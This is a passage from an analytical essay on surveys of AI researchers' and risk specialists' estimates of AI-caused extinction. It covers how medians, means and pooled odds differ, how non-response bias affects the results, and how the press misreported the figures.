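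Müller and Bostrom describe the divide as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, which doesn't fit well with their own description of the AGI attendees. Enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the divide either, since attendees at the philosophy conference were often critical of claims that AI would advance easily and still gave an average estimate of 18%.

Both groups with high estimates had also attended events run by the people who sent the questionnaire. The invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, and most recipients in the other two groups had probably never heard of him. The groups were small. If one of the 29 most-cited researchers had answered 90% instead of 10%, their mean would have risen from 8% to almost 11%, and the gap would have shrunk from threefold to 2.2-fold.

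The XPT gives a smaller gap. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, Grace and colleagues report these medians from the tournament:

| XPT group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.1% to 0.75% |

The general experts' median is 1.6 times the AI experts' median and 2.4 times the median of experts in nuclear and biological risk. The largest gap in the tournament is between the specialists and the superforecasters, whose median is about an eighth of the AI experts'.

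### Why the XPT's gap is smaller

The gap is threefold in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 1.6-fold in the XPT, compared with fivefold between the summit and ESPAI. Most of the disagreement might disappear when everyone answers the same question, but these figures are not enough to conclude that it does.

The survey by Müller and Bostrom doesn't support that conclusion. Its threefold gap is a ratio of means, and the separate surveys give ratios of means between 2.1 and 3.3, so its gap is near the top of their range. Müller and Bostrom's result shows that a substantial gap can remain when the wording is identical. Only the XPT's gap is clearly smaller, and there could be several reasons for that.

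One difference is the outcome each survey asked about. The XPT asked about extinction alone, while the summit and ESPAI also included permanent disempowerment. The XPT's general experts gave 4.75% and the summit's attendees gave 25%, a fivefold difference between two groups of specialists in existential risk. The XPT's AI experts gave 3% and ESPAI's respondents gave 5%, a much smaller difference. If the choice of outcome explains this, the two communities disagree mostly about whether humans will permanently lose control, and much less about whether everyone will die. The summit attendee who put extinction below 10% but saw a significant further chance of disempowerment fits this reading. But the summit also covered every cause and took place more than three years later, so the choice of outcome can't explain the whole gap.

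Another reason is that the XPT's "AI experts" included both safety researchers and other AI researchers, which makes the gap look smaller. Suppose safety researchers give an average estimate of 25% and other AI researchers an average of 5%. If 40% of the "AI experts" are safety researchers, the group's average is 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 5%, or 13%. The safety researchers' average is then about 1.9 times the group's, although it is 5 times the average of the other AI researchers.

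Participants' views could also have converged during the months of discussion, but this seems unlikely, because Karger and colleagues found that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. They don't report whether the different kinds of expert, whose views started out closer together, persuaded each other.

Finally, the small gap could be due to chance. The confidence intervals of the general experts and the AI experts overlap, and the tournament had too few experts to establish whether the groups agree. If the uncertainty in each median is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the two intervals together imply that the true ratio could be from about a quarter to about ten. That range includes no gap, a gap in the opposite direction, and the fivefold gap between the summit and ESPAI.

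Studies that separate the groups more clearly find larger differences. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. He recruited most of his safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk. Respondents rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

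| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

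Safety researchers and academics were 1.7 points apart on whether people overstate the risks, which is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of all the answers. They were much closer on whether AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and disagreed more about whether humans could still switch such systems off. Academics also mostly agreed that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. This is consistent with their median estimate of 5%, which is high for a disaster of this size.

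Field's results can't be turned into a ratio of probabilities, and they are based on very few safety researchers. Every average he reports for that group is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Seven people from one programme can't represent a community, but a difference this large would be surprising if the two groups held similar views.

Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked, even when the question is nearly the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of ESPAI's general question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard, before it began. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with ESPAI's 5% and 16.2%. The new version added a remark about AI advancing "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and AI had advanced for more than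 two years between the surveys. Those changes could account for some of the tenfold difference in medians, but the audience was also self-selected, and its members gave higher estimates than the leaders of existential risk organisations did at the summit.

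## Summarising the answers: medians, means and the minority with high estimates

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues supports three accurate but different summaries of how likely AI researchers think disaster is. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 5%, and the mean of the same 1,321 answers was 16%. When the question was about losing control of AI systems, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The choice of summary also affects the gap between communities, because the medians of the summit and ESPAI differ fivefold but their means differ only 2.4-fold.

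### An invented group of 100 researchers

A small example shows how the figures come apart. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the chance of disaster as follows.

| Answer | People | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 0.45 points |
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 points |
| 15% | 30 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 10 | 5 points |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 points |

When the 100 answers are ordered from lowest to highest, the 50th and 51st are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is 14.95%, about three times the median. The 15 people who answer 50% or 90% account for 64% of the mean, while the 45 who answer 1% account for only 3% of it. Of the 100 people, 45 answer 10% or more.

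Statisticians also use the *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, they convert each probability *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), average those, and convert the result back to a probability. The five answers have log-odds of about −4.60, −2.94, −1.73, 0 and 2.20. Weighted by the number of people, they average −2.77, which means odds of about 1 to 16, or a probability of 5.9%. This is far below the ordinary mean because 1% is as far from 50% as 99% is on the log-odds scale, so the 45 people with very low answers lower the average a lot.

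### The shape of the real answers

ESPAI's answers are similarly lopsided. The median answer to the general question was 5%, so at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less. Grace and colleagues report that 47% gave at least 10%, which leaves at most 3% who gave an answer in between.

These figures also put bounds on the average of the high answers. Even if half of the respondents gave exactly 5% and another 3% gave just under 10%, they would contribute only 2.8 points to the mean of 16.2%. The remaining 47% must therefore account for at least 13.4 points, or 83% of the mean, so their average answer was at least 28%. It can't have been more than 35%, or their answers alone would have pushed the mean above 16.2%. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for each question.

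| ESPAI 2023 question | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more | Average answer of those people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 28–35% |
| Control version | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 28–38% |
| Dated version (100 years) | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 27–35% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 5% | 9% | 38% | 13–25% |

The answers from the more worried half of AI researchers thus average nearly as high as the summit's mean of 34%. This compares part of one group with the whole of another, so the gap between the groups remains. But despite the field's low median, many of its researchers gave estimates that would be unremarkable in the risk-focused community.

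The share of respondents giving at least 10% is only somewhat smaller for "extremely bad" outcomes than for the general version (38% against 47%), but the respondents in that share gave much lower numbers. Asking respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes may therefore mainly discourage very high answers.

People who gave high estimates of disaster were often optimistic overall, so the worried minority did not all expect the worst. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Nearly two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome.

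### Round numbers

People who estimate probabilities tend to choose round numbers, so many give the same answer. If the median falls inside one of these clusters, answers can change a lot without moving the median. If all 30 people at 15% in the invented group switched to 40%, the mean would rise from 14.95% to 22.45%, but the median would still be 5%.

A median at the edge of a cluster of answers can also jump when very few people change their estimates. If six of the invented researchers moved from 1% to 15%, the median would triple to 15%, while the mean would rise by less than one percentage point.

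In ESPAI, the median sometimes stays the same when the mean changes, and sometimes differs widely between similar sets of answers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. The median for the control version is twice that for the general version, although the share of respondents giving at least 10% differs by only four points (51% against 47%). With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. Naming loss of control may have raised estimates a little, but the median doubled mostly because of where the answers cluster.

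The fivefold gap between the summit and ESPAI is fragile for the same reason. On the dated version of the question, 41% of researchers gave an estimate of at least 10%. If slightly more than 50% had done so, the researchers' median would have been about 10% and the gap only 2.5-fold.

### Zeros and very small numbers

The geometric mean of odds has a different weakness, which is that a single answer of 0% or 100% can determine the result. A probability of zero has odds of zero, and a geometric mean is zero if any of the numbers in it is zero. One respondent who answers 0% therefore brings the group's estimate down to 0%, even if everyone else gave a high estimate. One who answers 100% pushes it up to 100%, and if a group includes both, the result is undefined.

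In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts. He could not use the geometric mean of odds directly because many respondents had entered 0% or 100%. His reanalysis covers only the questions about when AI will reach certain milestones, not those about extinction, but the same problem would arise wherever people enter zeros.

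The usual remedy is to replace extreme answers with less extreme ones, which statisticians call *winsorizing*, but the result depends on the replacement. Suppose ten of the 45 invented researchers at 1% had said 0% instead. Replacing their zeros with 0.1% gives a geometric mean of odds of 4.7%, while replacing them with one in a million gives 2.4%. An analyst couldn't tell from the survey answers which replacement is right. Adamczewski rejected the method for headline results because this subjective choice affects them so much.

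The median and the ordinary mean hardly depend on this choice. In the example, the median is 5% and the mean is about 14.9% either way. AI Impacts makes the same point about entries of 0% and 1% in the real survey.

Because of this robustness, the ordinary mean also hides real disagreement among people who think the risk is small. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster gives 10% and another gives 1%. If the second forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. In the survey's timing data, he found that the ordinary mean roughly matched what the geometric mean would give if every forecast below 10% were counted as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%. He thought this threw away an extreme amount of information.

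### Which summary to use

The median is the natural choice for summarising a typical researcher's view. It is also the best starting point for comparing typical members of two communities, provided the reader checks whether it falls at the edge of a cluster of answers.

A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs one probability that draws on everyone's judgement, and the median ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. The ordinary mean is the probability the government would reach if it picked a researcher at random and trusted that person completely. Using the mean makes sense if somebody in the group is probably right but nobody can tell who. However, it can give a few overconfident people a lot of influence.

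The geometric mean of odds suits a case in which every researcher has made an equally good attempt to interpret the evidence, with errors in both directions. One advantage is that if new evidence doubles everyone's odds of disaster, the group's odds double too. In the invented group, by contrast, doubling everyone's odds raises the ordinary mean from 14.95% to about 21%, only a 1.5-fold increase in odds. But the geometric mean is useful only if people mean their extreme answers literally, and Adamczewski warns that such answers may simply be overconfident. He was unsure which method was best and used the median in his own charts, mainly for mathematical convenience. He rated his confidence that this was an improvement as "very low".

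For surveys about extinction, it is probably wise to report the ordinary mean as the pooled figure and say how much of it comes from the highest answers. The geometric mean could depend heavily on whether people answered 0.1% or one in a million, and a quick survey doesn't measure that difference reliably enough.

To judge whether serious concern is a fringe position, readers need the share of respondents at or above a stated threshold, which neither a median nor a mean provides. The result depends on the threshold chosen. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a majority of researchers (57.8%) gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, but only a minority (38%) gave them at least 10%.

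Adamczewski also recommends reporting the range that contains the middle half of the answers. By his calculation, the median researcher thought there was a 20% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2048, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 1% to 60%. Readers can easily mistake a confidence interval for this kind of range. A narrow confidence interval means the survey was large enough to locate the average precisely, even if respondents disagreed enormously. He also plotted the interval that would contain 95% of individual forecasts, and it covered almost the entire chart.

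Sometimes no single number describes the group well. Adamczewski found that forecasts of whether machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100 formed two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. An average near the middle would describe a view that few respondents held.

Comparisons between two communities should use the same summary for both. Switching from medians to means raises the figure most for groups whose typical estimate is low, since nobody can answer below zero but some people can answer far above 5%. In a group with a typical estimate near 50%, like the audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, answers can fall far to either side. Comparing the risk-focused community's mean with AI researchers' median would therefore exaggerate the gap, and comparing its median with their mean would understate it.

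### How the press reported the results

Journalists most often reported the median as a figure the researchers had agreed on. A typical headline was Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, although the question also covered permanent disempowerment. Gizmodo also wrote that AI would "become uncontrollable", which is closer to the version of the question about control, where the median was 10%.

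BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributed the 5% estimate to over 1,500 researchers. The 1,500 figure presumably comes from the 57.8% of respondents, about 1,560 of 2,704, who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If so, the article reported "at least 5%" as "5%" and omitted the higher estimates.

IFLScience described 5% as the "mean prediction" for both the general question and the one with a 100-year limit. The actual means were 16.2% and 14.4%, about three times as high.

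The article also repeated a mistake from the survey paper, in which Grace and colleagues wrote that up to 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance. They must have meant at least 10%, because the median was exactly 10% and would have been higher if 51% had answered above 10%. The share answering at least 10% could be much larger than the share answering above 10%, because 10% is a popular answer. If the 30 invented researchers at 15% had said 10% instead, 45 people would still be at 10% or more, but only 15 would be above it.

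Academics quote selectively as well. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the forecast for machines doing every task, which was decades earlier than the forecast for every occupation, and the seventh gave both.

A median of 5% is the middle estimate, not the share of researchers who expect extinction. Five of the 100 invented researchers do think disaster more likely than not, but that number matches the median only by coincidence. If the ten people at 50% moved to 60%, fifteen would think so, and the median would still be 5%. TIME (2024) used safer wording when it reported that a majority of respondents thought the chance was at least 5%.

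## Checking who answered the surveys

A survey sent to a broad range of researchers can still suffer from *non-response bias*, which arises when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't. Grace and colleagues sent the 2023 ESPAI to 18,459 working email addresses, and about 15,700 of the recipients never answered. If worried researchers were more willing to take part, the 5% median overstates how worried the field is.

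The bias from non-response equals the share of people who didn't answer, multiplied by the difference in opinion between those who answered and those who didn't. Suppose 45% of respondents put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, but only 25% of non-respondents would. With a response rate of 15%, the survey overstates the true share by 0.85 × 20, or 17 percentage points. With a response rate of 60%, the error would be 8 points. If the two groups agree, a low response rate causes no bias.

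### How ESPAI recruited people

A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be heavily biased, so how Grace and colleagues persuaded people to take part matters more than the rate.

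The survey team first offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment should reduce bias because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer. Paying more may not raise the response rate further. When a commenter suggested $100, Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had tried this the year before and that if anything it had lowered the response rate.

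The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. However, it named some of the researchers and their affiliations and linked to earlier editions, which had received a lot of press coverage, so some people could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk. In 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the more pessimistic Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and some with none. Each combination had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. Grace was trying to raise the response rate and changed other details at the same time, so this was not a careful experiment, but if MIRI's logo had strongly attracted pessimists, the response rates would probably have differed.

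### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

In a discussion of the *2022 ai expert survey results*, a member of the survey team admitted that they had no data on selection bias. Someone in the discussion suggested looking up the demographics of people who hadn't answered. Grace and colleagues did this for the 2023 edition, using public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

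| Group | Presence among respondents | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as academics |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Less probability on extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 57.8% of all respondents |
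| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | People with a first degree from Asia had a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for Europe and North America |

Some of these imbalances are large, but correcting them would hardly change the result. Industry researchers and highly cited authors gave much the same answers as everyone else, and women made up only about a tenth of each sample. Adding the missing researchers from Asia would probably raise the estimates slightly.

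Earlier surveys had similar checks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, reports a response rate of 21% and only small demographic differences between 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to be academics, as in 2023.

All these checks compare people's careers, so they could miss differences in opinion between those who answered and those who didn't. A professor who finds talk of extinction absurd can have the same age, employer and citation count as one who worries about it. A more direct check is to ask the people who didn't answer, as Müller and Bostrom tried to do after their survey of 2012 and 2013. They picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and urged them by personal email to respond, and three did.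 On average, these three predicted that human-level AI would arrive no later than their groups had predicted, but three people can't represent the rest, and the comparison didn't cover estimates of risk. One conference speaker had written that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

### What the critics object to

ESPAI has drawn similar complaints. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered but regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless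 speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people who get less email and people "keen to have their voices heard". She also criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

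Of these three, only Dietterich didn't answer because he was sceptical, which is the kind of non-response that would inflate the 5%. Van Erven's answers are in the data. Mitchell's reason for not answering had little to do with her opinion of extinction, and Grace and colleagues could test her point about seniority. Senior people did respond less, but the table above shows that those who responded were about as worried as other respondents.

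Dietterich's objection to assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist applies to the question about long-run impact. The three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment don't include that assumption, and their median answers were also 5% or 10%. Van Erven's complaint is about wording, which could raise everyone's answers even if every invitee responded.

The other common criticism is that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the survey. AI Impacts replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. This answers the charge that the team skewed its results to please its funders, but not the milder charge that funders choose researchers who already share their interests, and that those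 researchers then choose the questions. Readers can check for this influence because Grace and colleagues published their full questionnaire and anonymised data.

### The reply of October 2025

Grace answered the critics at length in October 2025. Critics had suspected that sceptics started the survey and quit in disgust at the questions about extinction. Few people can have done that, since 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

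A further 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. AI Impacts thinks they matter little because they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. But if all 492 had answered below 5% on the question about long-run impact, the share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance would have been 49% instead of 57.8%, and the median would have been just below 5%. This is a worst case, since many presumably left because they were busy.

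Some people also suspected that AI safety researchers had flooded the survey. These researchers probably did respond more than others, and a few wrote in to make sure that their colleagues had received invitations. But they must nearly all be among the 10.3% of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines. Even if everyone in that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and all of them were excluded, about 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%, so the median would not change.

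Grace's best evidence comes from the other end of the scale. Some respondents had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject, meaning that at most it had come up in conversation a few times. Such people are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about extinction, and few of them would have recognised its organisers. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. (People who had thought about it more gave somewhat higher estimates, which raises a separate question about selection and knowledge.)

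This result makes it very unlikely that the 5% came from people who were already very worried. It is weaker evidence about people who did not respond. If someone like Dietterich, who has considered the subject and finds the questions misguided, had answered, he would not belong to the group that had thought little about it. The agreement between the groups is also weak evidence if respondents wrote 5% only to mean "unlikely".

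AI Impacts also asked people in 2024 why they were declining. Only 12 replied, and two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, like support for slowing AI down. From this, Grace roughly guessed that opinion might explain about 10% of refusals, though she thought even that unlikely. If 10% of non-respondents refused for such reasons and would all have given low estimates, and the rest resembled the respondents, a measured share of 45% would mean a true share of about 41%.

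### How much bias would it take?

When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter was unwilling to learn much from a survey that 85% of invitees had not answered, and noted that some leading medical journals expect response rates above 60%. Paul Christiano replied in the same thread, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), by asking how large the resulting bias might be, which a simple formula helps to answer.

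Call a researcher "worried" if they would put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Let *p* be the true share of worried people among everyone invited, and *s* their share among respondents. Suppose unworried people respond at a rate *q* and worried people are *r* times as likely to respond, so their rate is *rq*. Worried respondents then make up *prq* of everyone invited, and unworried respondents make up (1 − *p*)*q*. The rate *q* cancels out of the worried share:

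*s* = *prq* / (*prq* + (1 − *p*)*q*) = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

Multiplying out gives *s*(1 − *p*) = *pr*(1 − *s*), and solving for *p* gives

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

The true odds are the measured odds divided by *r*. The table uses an overall response rate of 15% and a measured share of 45%, near the middle of ESPAI's range.

| Worried people's likelihood of responding, relative to others (*r*) | Response rate of worried people | Response rate of others | True share of worried people |
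|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15% | 15% | 45% |
| 1.5 times | 19.1% | 12.8% | 35% |
| 2 times | 23.3% | 11.6% | 29% |
| 3 times | 31.5% | 10.5% | 21% |

Christiano thought a threefold difference in response was implausibly large, and even a twofold one would have surprised him, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest demographic differences in response were about 1.5-fold, and he thought opinion might affect response about as much, in either direction. If so, a measured 40% could really be 30% or 50%. The commenter still thought a 15% response rate made it impossible to rule out serious bias, and mentioned a computer science professor whose colleagues seemed less worried than the survey suggested.

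The commenter is right that the response rate can't settle the matter. In the survey, 45% of respondents gave disaster at least a 10% chance. Without assumptions about the 85% who didn't respond, the true share could be anywhere from 7% (if none of them are worried) to 92% (if they all are). Christiano's argument is the main reason to think the range is narrower, and it rests on his judgement of how strongly people's opinions could affect their reaction to a vague email offering $50. That judgement seems reasonable. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, a fifth of the field would still give disaster at least a 10% chance, which is too many people to call a fringe.

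The median is more sensitive to who responded. Of the respondents, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance and 42.2% gave them less, a ratio of 1.37 to 1. By the same formula, the true median would be below 5% if people in the first group were more than 1.37 times as likely to respond as the others. Grace and colleagues found a larger imbalance than that between academics and industry researchers. The median might then drop to a popular lower answer such as 1% or 2%, so the 5% is only a rough estimate.

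The critics' objection therefore weakens one possible explanation of the gap between the risk-focused community and the broader field. If ESPAI attracted too many worried researchers, the broader field is even less worried than it appears, and the true gap is more than fivefold.

### A larger survey with a different question

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers without asking them for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving little room for other ideas of what is risky. They emailed 99,516 researchers who had written recent AI preprints, sent two reminders and did not pay respondents. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 50% more than ESPAI had.

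AI Impacts gives the UCL survey's response rate as 4% and ESPAI's as 15%, but the two figures are calculated differently. The 4% is analysed responses divided by invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues started with 5,318 completed surveys and excluded those without recorded consent. They give their response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. ESPAI's 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question and leaves out dead email addresses. Completed surveys made up 5.3% of all addresses tried for the UCL survey and 13.2% for ESPAI. ESPAI's response rate was higher by any of these measures. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report comparing respondents with non-respondents, but they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

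The team's best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

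O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure for existential risk a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". She adds that the 3% is an incomplete picture, because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The last three categories in the table add up to 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. That is a small minority, but no single worry reached 11%.

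These results don't contradict ESPAI's. A researcher who is sure that AI will spread misinformation, and who sees a 5% chance that it will destroy humanity, could still name misinformation as the main worry. ESPAI's respondents had similar priorities. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. Respondents in both surveys were also mostly optimistic. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

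The UCL survey therefore supports ESPAI's sample in one respect, because a separate team, funded by the British public research funder rather than existential risk donors, found researchers with much the same everyday concerns. It can't confirm the 5%, because no respondent gave a probability. It shows that very few AI researchers put extinction first, unlike people who have made preventing it their job.

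The survey also gives some support to Dietterich's complaint about assuming that human-level machines will arrive. Of the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%).

### The same checks for the risk-focused community

Surveys of the risk-focused community have much higher response rates, at 56% for Clarke and colleagues in 2020 and 38% for Bensinger in 2021. A high response rate reduces the error from people ignoring an invitation, but not the error from people never receiving one. When the invitation list is compiled by hand, there is also no wider population to compare the respondents with.

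Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they answered. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was puzzled that Bensinger's figures were so much higher than those from similar groups, and suspected that people with high estimates were overrepresented or that something had encouraged high answers. Besides Bensinger's own views, an online discussion of the survey might have influenced respondents. ESPAI mostly avoids this problem by sending a vague invitation to strangers, but that is almost impossible in a community where people know one another.

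Organisers of small expert surveys also can't always be sure who answered. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, drew 53 responses, fewer than its organisers had hoped. Because the form was anonymous, they couldn't rule out that invitees had forwarded it to people who weren't invited.

The published results from the 2026 summit include only people who were invited and who consented to publication. The organisers acknowledged that requiring consent added to the bias from the guest list, but didn't say how many attendees refused, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

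Readers complained mainly about who was invited. One argued that the organisers had selected heavily for agreement with a single cluster of views, centred on effective altruism and a few shared offices. He thought this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser said the description of the cluster was fair for an event on existential risk. Another reader named several schools of thought outside it, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, and people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact. An attendee guessed that about half of the schools on that list were decently represented.

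It is hard to tell whether a fuller guest list would have raised or lowered the median. MIRI's staff gave a median of 70% in Bensinger's survey, and campaigners for a pause presumably also give high estimates, but academics would probably have lowered the median. Readers also objected that some attendees had seen memos arguing for particular priorities before they answered, though this seems more likely to have affected their views on spending than their probability estimates.

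The published answers allow a rough test of how much the missing people could matter. The middle half of the 59 answers ran from 14% to 50%, so it would have taken about 30 more people answering 14% or less to lower the median from 25% to 14%, or about 30 more answering 50% or more to raise it to 50%. Nobody answered below 5%, so lowering the summit's median to the AI researchers' 5% would take nearly as many extra people, all answering 5% or less, as the original 59.

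## Repeating the measurement as AI advanced, 2016 to 2026

The most recent round of ESPAI took place in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so researchers had apparently moved their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier, as they also did in 2023.

Repeated surveys can help distinguish between explanations for the gap. If the gap exists only because the risk-focused community noticed a danger early, it should close as AI improves and ordinary researchers grow more worried. If it comes from who joins which group, it could last indefinitely.

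### What changed between 2016 and 2023

AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in each round, so the answers can be compared over time. The table shows the first three rounds, using figures from Grace and colleagues. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, while full automation of labour covers every occupation.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
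| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| "Extremely good" long-run outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

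The forecast date for HLMI moved only about two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to a preliminary 2059. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes the timeline as about eight years shorter, because HLMI had gone from 45 years away to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so calendar dates are a better measure of whether people changed their minds.

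Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. The shift is too large to be an effect of question format. Even the format that produced later dates in 2023 gave 34 years until HLMI, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

Researchers revised their forecasts for specific tasks much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. The forecast for full automation of labour has been erratic, moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for HLMI, a nearly identical milestone, moved slightly earlier. The only safe conclusion from these dates is that researchers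 expected general human-level AI sooner in 2023 than in 2022, probably by more than a decade.

Attitudes changed too, mostly before 2022. The median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome halved, and support for more safety research rose from about half of respondents to more than two thirds. Researchers also became more likely to consider it an important problem that an advanced AI might, in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's words, give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% rated this problem very important or among the most important in the field. Despite these changes, the median estimate for disaster stayed at 5%.

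### How timelines can shorten without raising the risk

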